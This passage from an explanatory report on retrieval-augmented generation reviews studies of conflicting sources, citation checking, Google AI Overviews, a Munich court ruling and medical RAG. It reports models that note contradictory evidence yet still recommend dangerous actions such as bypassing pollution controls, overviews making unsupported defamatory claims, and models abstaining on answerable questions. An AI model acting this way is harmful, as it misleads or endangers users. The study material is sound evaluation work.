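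Because CONFLICTS contains so little misinformation, Khatri and colleagues created more. They took 96 questions on which the sources agreed and, in each, rewrote one source to give a plausible wrong answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled 52% of these cases as misinformation, and the decision models labelled between 7% and 67%. The decision model with the highest rate also mislabelled 18% of the unaltered cases as misinformation. Most of the decision models gave the misinformation label a higher probability when a source was false, even if they chose another label. Developers could therefore catch more false sources by setting a lower threshold for that label.

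### From the type to an answer

*ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that detects conflicts, classifies them and applies a different rule to each type. It compares every pair of retrieved passages, so five passages require ten comparisons. A small classifier handles the 73% of pairs on which it is confident and sends the rest to a language model. This cost 62% less than having the language model check every pair, but correctly identified whether there was a conflict in 90.8% of pairs, compared with 95.1%.

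If the conflict comes from a change over time, ConflictRAG uses the latest source and mentions the change. If it is a difference of opinion, the system presents every view with its source. For a factual contradiction, a language model scores each source from 0 to 1 on authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency with the other sources. The program gives more weight to criteria on which the sources differ. For each criterion it calculates

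E = −(1 / ln m) Σ p ln p

weight = (1 − E) / Σ (1 − E)

where m is the number of sources, p is a source's share of the total score on that criterion, and the second sum runs over all the criteria. It then ranks the sources by

closeness = D⁻ / (D⁺ + D⁻)

where D⁺ is the source's distance from the best possible combination of scores and D⁻ its distance from the worst.

Suppose the system treats revisions B and D as a factual contradiction. Both come from the manufacturer, so both score 0.9 for authority. Their shares are equal, so E is 1 and authority gets no weight. They score 0.3 and 0.9 for recency, which gives shares of 0.25 and 0.75 and an E of 0.81. If their other scores are also tied, recency gets all the weight and the system picks revision D with a closeness of 1. But if someone scanned revision B last month and the model mistakes the scan date for the issue date, the system picks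 revision B, also with a closeness of 1.

In a test on 200 factual conflicts, this scoring picked the right source 82.7% of the time, compared with 78.3% when the language model chose directly and 53.4% for random choice. On a set of questions with planted conflicts, ConflictRAG answered 71.4% correctly, compared with 65.3% for the best competing system and 53.4% for ordinary RAG. When Wang and colleagues removed the classification step and treated every conflict as factual, accuracy fell by 7.9 points.

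Another approach is to train models to write down their judgements about the documents before answering. *From Evidence to Judgment* (Mishra, Sharma et al., 2025) tested this with four open models. Each model first decides whether each document supports an answer, then names the type of conflict, and finally answers or abstains. On 736 new questions, the trained models correctly decided whether to answer 93–98% of the time. Always answering would have been right 83% of the time, and none of the untrained models did clearly better than that. The models' F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and unnecessary abstentions, rose from at most 0.429 before training to at least 0.826 afterwards.

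The training did not consistently make models better at choosing the right answer. The share of responses that adopted it rose in 7 of 12 comparisons, which could easily be chance. The questions that required abstention had documents that could not support an answer, which is a different problem from two documents supporting opposite answers. A written verdict for each document still gives an engineer something to check when the system goes wrong.

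### Does the answer mention the disagreement?

A long answer may contain many claims, only some of which are in dispute. Ordinary checks often accept a claim if any retrieved document supports it, even if another contradicts it. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, instead have a language model split the answer into separate claims and compare each claim with each document. They then calculate two scores:

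ConflictScore-Count = claims that some documents support and others contradict / all claims

ConflictScore-Ratio = average of [ contradicting / (supporting + contradicting) ]

where the average is over all claims and the terms in brackets are numbers of documents. Lower scores are better.

Suppose an answer tells the mechanic to tighten the bolts to 85 N·m, work in a cross pattern and fit new washers. Revisions B and D both support the last two claims, but revision B contradicts the torque. The count is 1/3, or 0.33, and the ratio is (1/2 + 0 + 0) / 3, or 0.17. If the answer had instead stated that revision D gives 85 N·m and revision B gave 110 N·m, each document would support part of that claim. The method counts partial support as support, so both scores would fall to 0.

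This is a sensible measure for a report on a contested subject, which should cover both sides. It is less suitable when a manual is outdated, because it penalises a plain "85 N·m", which is the answer the mechanic should get.

The underlying check correctly determined whether a claim had conflicting evidence in 93.5% of 2,293 test cases. Liu and colleagues then had three models write 100 reports each from contradictory web pages. With a basic prompt, 51–54% of the claims were disputed. Telling the models to be cautious and acknowledge conflicts lowered this by one or two percentage points. More detailed instructions worked no better, and with Qwen3-32B the share rose from 53.9% to 55.8%. This may be partly because detailed instructions produce sentences like "A reports X; B reports Y". If the program splits such a sentence into two claims, it counts each one as disputed, even though the report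 as a whole is balanced.

Showing a model which of its claims are disputed and letting it answer again was more useful. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, this raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 84.9% to 89.0%. But it can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Asked whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore, one model correctly answered that only importing and selling it are illegal. After seeing that four authoritative-looking pages contradicted this, it changed its answer to yes.

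### The newest and the most authoritative source

Choosing the newest source works for the pump if the system reads the dates correctly and the new value applies to that pump. An old pump that still has the original, stronger bolts might need the old torque, and 85 N·m could leave them too loose. A recent web page can also repeat an old value, so a later publication date doesn't always mean a newer value.

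Models may not use dates much. Khatri and colleagues removed every publication date from the search results, and in a separate test added a ranking by date. Neither change significantly affected how accurately any decision model identified the type of conflict. The models seem to recognise outdated pages from phrases such as "former" or "as of", which a withdrawn manual may not contain.

Authority is the next obvious tie-breaker, and models already apply it to some extent. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of tables that differed in one fact about an invented person, place or product. They then attributed the tables to invented sources and measured how far the model's answer shifted:

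source preference = P(A | sources shown) − P(A | no sources shown)

where P(A) is the probability the model gives to the first table's answer. Overall, the models trusted government agencies most, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with a higher circulation and accounts with more followers, although popularity is weak evidence of accuracy.

A preference for official sources would help against a careless forum post, but it can't help a model choose between revision B and revision D, because both come from the same manufacturer. Schuster and colleagues also found that repeating a weaker source's claim could reverse the models' preferences. Further training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences.

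### Copies that look like confirmation

Counting sources is reasonable when they obtained their information separately. Suppose there are two possible torques, equally likely at the start, and every source is right 80% of the time. Each source then multiplies the odds on its value by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. If three independent sources give 110 N·m and one gives 85, the odds on 110 are

4 × 4 × 4 / 4 = 16 to 1

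If the three sources are parts suppliers that all copied revision B, they count as one source, and the odds are 4 / 4, or even. Three web pages that agree may therefore be no stronger evidence than one.

Copying is common in news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because their sample left out most of the collection and so missed many matches. The copies came mainly from news agencies, newspapers with the same owner and syndicated material.

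The researchers then gave four models false claims about invented people and asked whether each claim was true. The table shows how often the models accepted the claims.

| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three identical reports, with a note that they are reprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
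| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The two small models treated reprints as confirmation, and the note made no significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost any claim after one report. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note completely, but a real system would first have to detect that the reports were reprints. When the three reports had different wording and no note, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every false claim. The models had no other way to judge these claims, and they accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates.

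Removing copied reports before the model sees them makes it less likely to accept false claims. Metales and colleagues inserted false claims into real articles and found that showing phi4 only one report from each group of copies lowered its acceptance rate for those claims from 57–67% to 9%. The method also lowered acceptance of true claims by 2.4 to 10 percentage points, depending on the model. Rewritten copies are harder to detect. The text-comparison program found 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 600 articles that three language models had reworded. Comparing the names in the articles identified most of those rewrites, but only 17% of naturally occurring derivative articles.

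A more direct test is to check where each source got its information. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) includes instructions for grouping sources by "evidence root". Pages that republish the same datasheet or press release share a root, while two people who each gathered facts about the same event have separate roots. An answer passes only if its sources have at least two roots. Similarly, the Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide to reviewing medical trials, tells reviewers to link all the reports of one study, as *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) notes.

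Warning a model about copies is a cruder remedy. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) reports that the warning can also weaken the effect of evidence that isn't a copy. Asking several AI agents to vote may not help either. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that three agents that share a model or a document collection may provide much less information than three independent agents would.

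### Noticing a contradiction and acting on it

A model can recognise that its sources disagree and still give dangerous advice. Yu, Xing and colleagues studied this in *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (May 2026), using six conversations of four questions each. In one, a company is planning a factory. The user first asks about the environmental effects of manufacturing, then whether construction can start before the environmental review is complete. Next, the user points out that the sources disagree about groundwater contamination and asks which are right. Finally, the user asks whether the company should bypass some pollution controls to cut construction costs by about 30%.

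At every turn, the program retrieved five passages and added them to those from earlier turns, keeping up to 12. The researchers had inserted misleading sentences, some of which falsely cited expert bodies, into 30% of the passages in the collection. They varied the turns at which these passages could appear. To check whether the third answer acknowledged the contradiction, they searched it for words such as "however" and "conflicting". A small language model judged whether each answer was dangerous.

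| Model | Acknowledged the contradiction in the third answer | Dangerous final answer, according to the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 44% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 45% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 43% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | 24% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 12% | 18% |

In single-question tests, the same judge had rated only 3–15% of answers as dangerous for the three models tested, so a developer who used only such tests would have missed the problem. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models gave more dangerous final answers. In a typical failure, the model mentioned the conflicting evidence but still recommended the dangerous action.

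These percentages are not reliable, because the judges agreed poorly with people. Yu and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Two human annotators reached 0.66 with each other, but the three AI judges reached only 0.12, 0.14 and 0.38 with the humans. On a sample of 194 answers, people rated 15% as dangerous, while the judges rated 32–55% as dangerous. The judges often flagged answers that discussed a risk without recommending it. The researchers also used a different judge for the 32-billion-parameter model, and that judge rated more answers as dangerous, so the last increase from 87% to 94% may be due to the judge.

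The main finding is more reliable than the figures. When people labelled the answers, the four smaller models were about equally likely to give a dangerous final answer whether or not they had acknowledged the contradiction. Human labels also supported the trend with model size. Among the Qwen2.5 conversations in which the model acknowledged the conflict, the share that ended in dangerous advice rose from 33% for the smallest model to 91% for the largest, although there were few such cases. The user's third message states that the sources conflict, so a model could acknowledge the conflict without having found it in the documents.

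Different prompts made nearly all the models acknowledge the contradiction more often, but the prompts' effect on safety varied. The table shows how often the judge rated the final answer dangerous.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 18% | 39% |
| Express uncertainty if the evidence conflicts | 35% | 17% | 47% |
| Evaluate the evidence critically | 57% | 19% | 52% |
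| Prefer recently retrieved documents | 64% | 16% | 55% |
| Identify and assess the contradictions first | 50% | 57% | 47% |

Human labels confirmed that allowing Qwen2.5-7B to express uncertainty helped, and its dangerous answers fell from 15% to 8%. They did not confirm the apparent harm from having Mistral-7B identify contradictions first, as its dangerous answers were at 6% before and 5% after. The instruction to prefer recent documents is a version of the newest-wins rule, but it judges recency by when a document was retrieved. A mechanic's system following that instruction would choose revision B whenever it retrieved that revision second.

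GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini almost never gave dangerous advice without special instructions. When told to identify the contradictions first, GPT-4o mini gave dangerous advice in 39% of cases and GPT-4o in 7%, though the judge may have scored the models' discussion of risks too harshly. Yu and colleagues did not report results for the strongest models of 2026. Developers should still test a system's final recommendations, because an answer that mentions the conflict can look careful but be just as dangerous as one that doesn't.

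### Resolve, report or abstain

A system should resolve a conflict when it has a good reason to prefer one source. For the pump, that reason could be the manufacturer's list of current revisions or a serial number that shows which bolts the pump has. The system should report the conflict when informed people disagree, as they do about the best schedule for replacing bearings. When only one answer can be right and nothing shows which one, the system should abstain from recommending either.

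*EviBench* (Shan, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule. The benchmark has 3,182 questions about products in online shopping videos, and it requires a model to abstain if the evidence is insufficient or if a conflict that matters to the question remains unresolved. In one example, a size chart gives 52 cm and the product details give 55 cm. A conflict about another feature of the product would not prevent an answer.

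| Model | Abstained when it should have | Abstained when it should have answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6% | 20.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.0% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 22.6% | 27.2% |

The commercial models abstained when necessary far more reliably than Qwen3-Omni-30B, but they also declined about one in five or six of the questions they could have answered. The instructions defined the possible states of the evidence and required a structured reply, which probably made abstention easier than in an ordinary conversation. In the test by Schuster and colleagues, models could choose "Can't be answered" when two invented facts conflicted, with nothing else to settle the matter. Several gave that option an average probability below 3%.

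The earlier confidence threshold, L / (1 + L), also applies to choosing between conflicting sources, where L is the harm of a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a right one. If two sources are equally credible, each has about a 0.5 probability of being right, which is enough only if L is below 1. ConflictRAG's 82.7% success rate in choosing between sources would be enough for L up to about 4.8. L is probably much higher for a bolt that may snap, so a general scoring formula is not good enough to choose the torque.

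A system that abstains can still report what it found. It can tell the mechanic that revisions B and D give different torques, recommend neither, and ask for the pump's serial number. Cattan and colleagues left clarifying questions out of their responses because they wanted a single approach for every type of conflict. In a workshop, though, asking for the serial number could turn an unresolved contradiction into two complementary answers. Giving both torques without asking would be risky, since a mechanic in a hurry might pick the higher one to be safe and snap the bolt.

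## Checking the finished answer against its sources

A system can have the right passages, settle any conflict between them, and still give the mechanic a claim that none of them supports. Developers can therefore add a check before the reader sees the answer. A program, usually a language model, splits the answer into separate claims and compares each with the passage it cites. If a claim fails, the system can delete it, have the model rewrite the answer, or decline to answer.

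### The support score

The usual result is the share of claims that pass:

support score = supported claims / all claims

Suppose the search returns revision D's page on fitting the coupling but misses the page with the torque table, so the model fills in a torque from memory.

| Claim in the answer | On the retrieved page? | If the claim is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the bolt threads | Yes | Little harm |
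| Fit new washers | Yes | Little harm |
| Start each bolt by hand | Yes | Little harm |
| Tighten in a cross pattern | Yes | The coupling may sit unevenly |
| Tighten to 110 N·m | No | A bolt may snap |

The score is 4/5, or 0.8. An answer with the right torque and an unsupported remark that the job takes ten minutes would also score 0.8. A longer answer can score higher with the same error. If the model adds 15 more instructions from the page, the score rises to 19/20, or 0.95, but the mechanic still gets the wrong torque of 110 N·m.

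Developers could weight each claim by the harm it might do. With a weight of 20 for the torque and 1 for each of the other four claims, the score falls to 4/24, or 0.17. But someone has to choose those weights. For a manual, it is probably better to withhold any torque, dose or limit that the source doesn't contain, whatever the overall score.

### What the check can catch

What the check catches depends on which pages the program compares each claim with.

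| Fault | Example | Compared with the cited page only | Compared with all retrieved pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No source supports the claim | "110 N·m", when no page gives a torque | Caught | Caught |
| The citation is wrong, but another page supports the claim | "85 N·m", citing the page on washers | Caught | Missed |
| The source supports the claim but is itself wrong | "110 N·m", citing revision B | Missed | Missed |

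A program that checks a claim against the cited page first and then the other pages can distinguish a misplaced citation from an invented claim, so it can correct the citation without deleting a true statement. Neither comparison can show that a source is outdated or wrong, so both would miss that revision B is obsolete and would have passed the advice to put glue on pizza.

The check also tests only the claims in the answer, so it would not catch that the Cessna system left out the instruction to turn off the master switch.

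### Questions the documents only partly cover

People often ask several things at once. If the documents cover only some of them, the system should answer those and abstain on the rest. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) describes a small pilot test of this, run in November, with five three-part questions about UK immigration, studying abroad and a software tool. Each question came with six versions of the reference material, which covered one, two or all three parts, for a total of 30 cases.

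Some versions of the source material can lead a model to a false conclusion. One version includes the health surcharge that a family must pay and the dependants' entitlement to the National Health Service, which is the same as the main visa holder's, but leaves out what the payment buys. A model may then tell the family that their healthcare is free, which nothing in the material supports.

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B answered every case five times with the material alone, then five more times with an added instruction to answer only from the material and point out anything the material didn't cover. Claude Haiku 4.5 also judged each part of each answer. Mohammadi later repeated the judging with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5.

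| Result | Haiku, no instruction | Haiku, with instruction | Llama, no instruction | Llama, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered parts answered anyway | 71% | 0% | 90% | 6% |
| Covered parts left unanswered | 0% | 0% | 1% | 7% |
| Covered parts with an unsupported claim added | 25% | 2% | 26% | 8% |
| The same, according to the stronger judge | 56% | 17% | 41% | 19% |

The instruction almost eliminated answers to parts of a question that the sources didn't cover. This agrees with Setiawan's result for missing answers, but the models Chen and colleagues tested often ignored a similar instruction.

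In most of the remaining errors, the answer overstated the source material. For example, according to the material, most programmes require an English test score of 6.5, but the answer gave 6.5 as the score needed. Similarly, an answer could present a manual's torque for most pumps as the torque for every pump, and the citation would still look right.

This kind of error is hard for judges to detect. On 30 parts that Mohammadi labelled without seeing the verdicts, the first judge's verdicts matched his labels on 20 and the stronger judge's on 22, and most of the mismatches concerned added claims. The comparison between models also depended on the judge. Without the instruction, Haiku handled 10 percentage points more of the parts correctly than Llama by the first judge's verdicts, but the stronger judge's verdicts showed no clear difference.

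Choosing a system by an ordinary support score can also penalise correct abstentions on these questions. RAGAS, a standard score of this kind, counts a sentence such as "I don't have that information" as an unsupported claim. Mohammadi scored 20 answers with it, and none got full marks, including five he had judged free of unsupported claims.

The pilot is too small to rank models, since one person wrote all the cases and only two models took part.

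### One claim in nine

After the glue answer, Google said that AI Overviews generally don't hallucinate. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* tested this on a large sample. For 40 days in March and April 2026, the researchers automatically collected trending US searches in 19 categories from Google Trends and entered each one in a fresh browser. Overviews appeared for 13.7% of the 55,393 searches and for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. About half of all the searches concerned sport, so the sample represents popular searches better than risky ones.

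The language model Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning split the overviews into 98,020 claims. It compared each claim with the text of all the pages the overview cited and gave the claim one of five labels.

| Label | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 84.6% | The overview named an Oscar winner, and a cited page confirmed it |
| Vague | 4.4% | The overview gave an end time for the 2026 Oscars, but the page gave that time for 2025 |
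| Ambiguous | 1.4% | Two cited pages gave different release years for a film |
| Incorrect | 2.7% | The overview had the Artemis II mission orbiting the Moon, but the page described a flyby |
| Omitted | 7.0% | No cited page mentioned the ticket seller that the overview named |

The last three labels make up 11.0% of the claims. The researchers counted "vague" claims as supported, although the Oscars example resembles the strengthening that Mohammadi found. Two people rechecked 100 labels, 20 of each kind, and agreed with 98. In the other two, the model had overrated the support.

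The true rate of unsupported claims could be lower. The program didn't read social media posts or videos, and many of the unsupported claims came from overviews that cited at least one post or video. If those posts and videos supported all of these claims, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather pages also changed before the program could read them, so accurate forecasts could look unsupported. On the other hand, comparing claims with all the cited pages lets misplaced citations pass. The model also missed about 17% of the facts when it split up the overviews, and nobody checked those.

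An overview contained about 13 claims on average. If each had an independent 89% chance of being supported, roughly

0.89¹³ ≈ 0.22

or 22% of overviews would be fully supported. The actual share was 41.9%, which suggests that the unsupported claims are concentrated in certain overviews. In 2.7% of overviews, fewer than half the claims had support.

### Supported but not true, true but not supported

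Other tests of AI Overviews have found much less support. Oumi, which makes the claim-checking program HallOumi, found that cited pages supported only 67% of claims in answers to short factual questions. Google called the testing flawed because it didn't reflect real searches, according to TechSpot.

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, used HallOumi to check overviews for about 3,500 health questions, many of them longer than a typical search. They estimated that the cited pages supported 57% of the statements that had a citation and could be checked. The estimate corrects for HallOumi being stricter than human readers, but the true figure could be anywhere from 45% to 69%.

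The result also depends on how researchers count claims without citations. Another 20.8% of the statements in the health overviews were factual but cited nothing. Counting those as unsupported would lower the 57% to about 40%. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* compared every claim with all the cited pages and found 94.8% support in its health category, the highest of any category. But that category contained only 74 overviews, all for trending searches. To compare two support scores, a developer needs to know which questions were asked, who or what checked the answers, and how uncited claims were counted.

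Oumi also found that 91% of overviews answered the question correctly, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by their sources. Agnoli and colleagues graded the health overviews against criteria written by physicians, and the grades had almost no correlation (0.01) with how well the sources supported the overviews. Overviews with no citations scored about as well as those with citations.

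One explanation suggested in the study is that the model writes the answer first and then finds pages that seem to match. If so, a citation would show where a reader can look up a fact but not where the model got it. The study can't distinguish this explanation from others, such as the cited pages being out of date.

### A German ruling on unsupported claims

On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for false statements in two AI Overviews (LG München I, 2026). *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) dates the ruling to 12 June, but the court's own text gives the May date.

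The case began with searches in January for a publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam". The overviews described the shop as a scam that lured customers into unwanted subscriptions, and connected the publisher with unrelated companies. The court found that none of the linked pages made that connection. The page listed first as a source, an article by a law firm, did not mention the publisher.

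Search engines in Germany usually have to act on unlawful content only after someone reports a clear violation, because they can't check every page they list. The court decided that this protection did not apply because Google's system had written new statements. It added that Google could have compared those statements with the pages they were based on, and had not done so even after the publisher complained. That comparison is essentially the check described above, and it should have caught a claim that appeared in none of the sources.

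Google argued that readers could follow the links and verify the summary. The court replied that a company is generally still liable for a statement even if readers could disprove it through further research. The overview read as a complete answer and gave no sign that it might be unreliable, so users had no particular reason to check it. The court also pointed out that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

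The court issued an interim injunction, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026) reported that Google would appeal. Google also repeated that people "can dig deeper and verify", according to The Decoder (2026).

It is less clear how the court would treat an overview that accurately repeats a false page. Part of its reasoning would still apply, because the overview would organise and summarise the material in its own words. But the court gave most weight to the claims that did not appear in any of the linked pages.

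### Whether readers open the citations

The limited evidence suggests that few people check answers against their sources. Agnoli and colleagues cite a 2025 study by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, as finding that people who see an AI Overview click fewer ordinary search results and rarely check its sources. They also cite research in which people trusted a model's answers more when the answers had citations. A citation can therefore make readers more confident even if they never open it.

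A randomised experiment described in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* found that overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% and increased searches that ended without a click by 33%, but did not make users more satisfied. These figures don't measure how often people open the pages an overview cites.

Mechanics and nurses have more reason to check citations than someone looking up a film, but these studies don't show how often they do. A company that relies on citations as a safeguard could record how often its staff open them. It could also show the exact supporting sentence beside each claim. A mechanic would then see, without opening the manual, that the 110 N·m figure has no supporting sentence.

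## Medical answers, where errors injure people

Doctors and patients who use retrieval systems depend on the same steps as the mechanic: searching, choosing evidence, handling conflicts and citing sources. Medicine is the best-studied example, because clinicians have graded hundreds of answers and the passages behind them. Most of the studies measure how dangerous an answer would be if someone followed it, and very few record what happened to a patient.

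### Following the evidence step by step

For *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), Kim, Sohn and colleagues had 18 medical experts check each step of an ordinary medical RAG system. The study used 100 questions that patients had asked doctors online and 100 in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each question came with a list of facts that an adequate answer must include, 1,924 in all. Nine medical students checked whether the retrieved and cited passages contained those facts. Nine residents and clinical fellows judged whether the answers were true and complete, without knowing which model had written them or whether it had used retrieval.

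GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B answered every question with and without retrieval. The search covered about 55 million articles and passages from medical journals, textbooks, clinical guidelines and Wikipedia, and returned 16 passages per question.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passages that were relevant | 21.8% | 21.8% |
| Necessary facts found in the retrieved passages | 40.7% | 40.7% |
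| Cited passages that were relevant | 41.3% | 43.0% |
| Relevant retrieved passages that the model cited | 48.5% | 27.4% |
| Answers with no false statement, without retrieval | 68.0% | 39.5% |
| Answers with no false statement, with retrieval | 62.0% | 38.5% |

For 31% of the questions, none of the 16 retrieved passages contained a necessary fact. When the search found relevant passages, the models left more than half of them uncited. Retrieval did not produce the expected improvement in accuracy. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by six points, though with only 200 questions, that drop could be due to chance.

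Poor retrieval also made answers less complete. When the search missed a necessary fact, Llama's completeness score for such facts fell from 46.7% without retrieval to 39.4% with it, so the model left out things it had included when answering from memory. When the search found the fact and Llama cited the passage, the score rose from 51.9% to 57.1%. Irrelevant passages also caused errors. GPT-4o gave 400 mg as the safest single dose of ibuprofen, citing a study that had used that dose but had not examined its safety. When asked whether poison ivy is contagious, Llama used retrieved passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy in its answer.

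Kim and colleagues then had the model draft an answer from memory and searched with that draft instead of the question. They also trained a filter on the experts' judgements to remove irrelevant passages. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same model without retrieval. The tests were five sets of medical questions and a collection of cases published in the medical journal JAMA.

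| Model | Medical questions, ordinary RAG | Medical questions, improved RAG | JAMA cases, ordinary RAG | JAMA cases, improved RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.1 | +6.6 | −0.3 | +5.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +0.7 | +2.6 | −0.7 | +3.5 |
| GPT-4o | +0.2 | +0.5 | −2.2 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.6 | −1.0 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

Every model did better with the improved system than with the ordinary one, but weaker models gained most. The two strongest of the nine models in the full test, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B, did no better with the improved system than with no retrieval. The researchers suggest that strong models already know most of what textbooks and published cases contain, so the passages add little and can still mislead. Their tests barely cover information that no model can learn in training, such as a hospital's own protocols, last month's guideline or a patient's records.

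Searching with a draft answer can miss the relevant evidence if the draft is wrong. In one child's case, the draft suggested parvovirus B19, so the search focused on that virus and missed the pages on ehrlichiosis, the correct diagnosis. In a blinded review of 40 real dermatology cases, the answers missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in six cases, with or without retrieval.

### A single library of guidelines

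A system for the UK's national clinical guidelines got much better results. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) publishes these guidelines, some of which are more than a hundred pages long. In *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence*, Lewis, Thio and colleagues (2025) divided 300 of them at their headings into 10,195 passages, splitting long sections further and merging very short ones. In a test with 7,901 queries, the search ranked the right passage first 81% of the time and in the top ten 99.1% of the time.

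On 70 questions, retrieval raised the faithfulness of o4-mini's answers by 64.7 percentage points, to 99.5%. Much of that gain comes from how faithfulness is measured. Each answer is compared with the NICE text, so a model that hasn't seen the text can lose points for sound advice that the text doesn't support. The ratings of seven clinical experts, who judged the answers of another model, GPT-4.1, to be 98.7% accurate, are better evidence. The paper also reports 67% fewer unsafe answers, but this compares GPT-4.1 with o4-mini, not the same model with and without retrieval.

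These results are compatible with Kim and colleagues' poor results. A question about what a guideline recommends can often be answered from one passage. The questions in the expert evaluation required nearly ten facts on average, and the search had to find them in a collection more than 5,000 times as large. The experts also judged whether answers were true and complete, which is a harder standard to meet than whether a text supports them.

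A hospital can also avoid having a model write the answer. Lewis and colleagues describe a chatbot for University College London Hospital that shows only word-for-word extracts from its guidelines. It found all the critical information in a test, though the test covered only six short documents.

A test by Google researchers shows how much medical answers depend on finding the right page. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues used BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians, to create 3,200 patient scenarios. Seven Gemini models wrote a plan for each scenario, and an AI grader checked whether the plan followed BMJ's recommendations. On a sample of 200 plans, the grader gave the same rating as physicians 89% of the time.

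Web search raised the share of plans that followed the recommendations by only 0.8 percentage points on average. Giving Gemini 3.8 Flash the relevant excerpt raised its share from 83.1% to 96.2%. The grading criteria came from the same reference work, so the excerpt came close to giving the model the answers, but the result shows what near-perfect retrieval could achieve. Full articles helped less than excerpts, probably because they include advice for other kinds of patients.

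When Gemini 3.8 Flash could choose up to five articles by title, it included the right one in 97.3% of cases about treatment but only 56.1% of cases that asked for a diagnosis. The symptoms in the diagnosis cases could indicate many conditions, much as the patient's history alone was often not enough to determine the diagnosis in SuffiCE's clinical cases. Retrieval therefore seems most useful after diagnosis.

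### Superseded advice and contradictory studies

The Google test also included a medical equivalent of revision B, with 630 scenarios in which BMJ Best Practice had recently changed its recommendation. Without documents, the models followed the new recommendation 70.9% of the time on average. Web search raised that average by 4.6 percentage points, and providing the new edition raised it by 15.0. When given the superseded edition instead, every model scored well below its result with no documents.

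Giving a model guidelines for the wrong region also sharply lowered its score on 731 pairs of scenarios in which American and international recommendations differ. A current, authoritative page that is correct in one country can therefore lead to the wrong treatment in another. Each guideline in a clinical collection needs to be labeled with its country as well as its date.

Research papers are harder to keep up to date than guidelines, since a journal doesn't normally withdraw a study just because a later one contradicts it. In *Contradictions in Context*, Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) tested how such contradictions affect models' answers. They prepared the same six questions about each of 1,476 medicines, such as how to use it and what its side effects are, and took the correct answers from leaflets issued through Australia's medicines regulator. Five open models answered from three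 sets of five research abstracts published between 1975 and 2025. One set contained the abstracts that ranked highest for the question. For the other two, a classifier picked the abstracts that contradicted the rest most for one set and least for the other.

The researchers report that ROUGE-1 scores fell by 18.2% with the most contradictory abstracts, but the scores they list for the five models imply a fall of about 13%. ROUGE-1 measures how many words an answer shares with the leaflet. It is a poor measure of safety because an answer that gives 100 mg instead of 10 mg loses only one matching word.

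| Abstracts given to the model | Average ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|
| Highest-ranked | 0.131 |
| Least contradictory | 0.118 |
| Most contradictory | 0.114 |

About three-quarters of this fall also occurs with the least contradictory abstracts, so most of it seems to come from using less relevant abstracts and only a small part from the contradictions. The experiment is a reasonable warning about old research, but it doesn't show how often contradictory abstracts lead to a wrong dose or a missed warning.

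A patient's own record can also mislead a model if a doctor has copied a mistaken diagnosis from note to note until it looks like established history. Linzmayer and Elhadad give this as one reason for testing how models respond to misleading sentences in medical questions. The two open models chose the wrong answer in 43% and 63% of cases after an invented clinical claim, and in 62% and 73% after a bare assertion. GPT-5.4 was more resistant but still often misled, as other models were by ClashEval's altered drug doses.

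The apparent source of the sentence made a large difference. When an authority seemed to assert the wrong answer, GPT-5.4 chose it 71 percentage points more often than it did without the sentence. The increase was 53 points when the sentence named no source and only 4 points when it came from the patient. Scepticism about patients' claims is useful when patients have misdiagnosed themselves, but it would also make the model more likely to accept an error in the record that a patient is trying to correct.

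### Exercise therapy for ME/CFS

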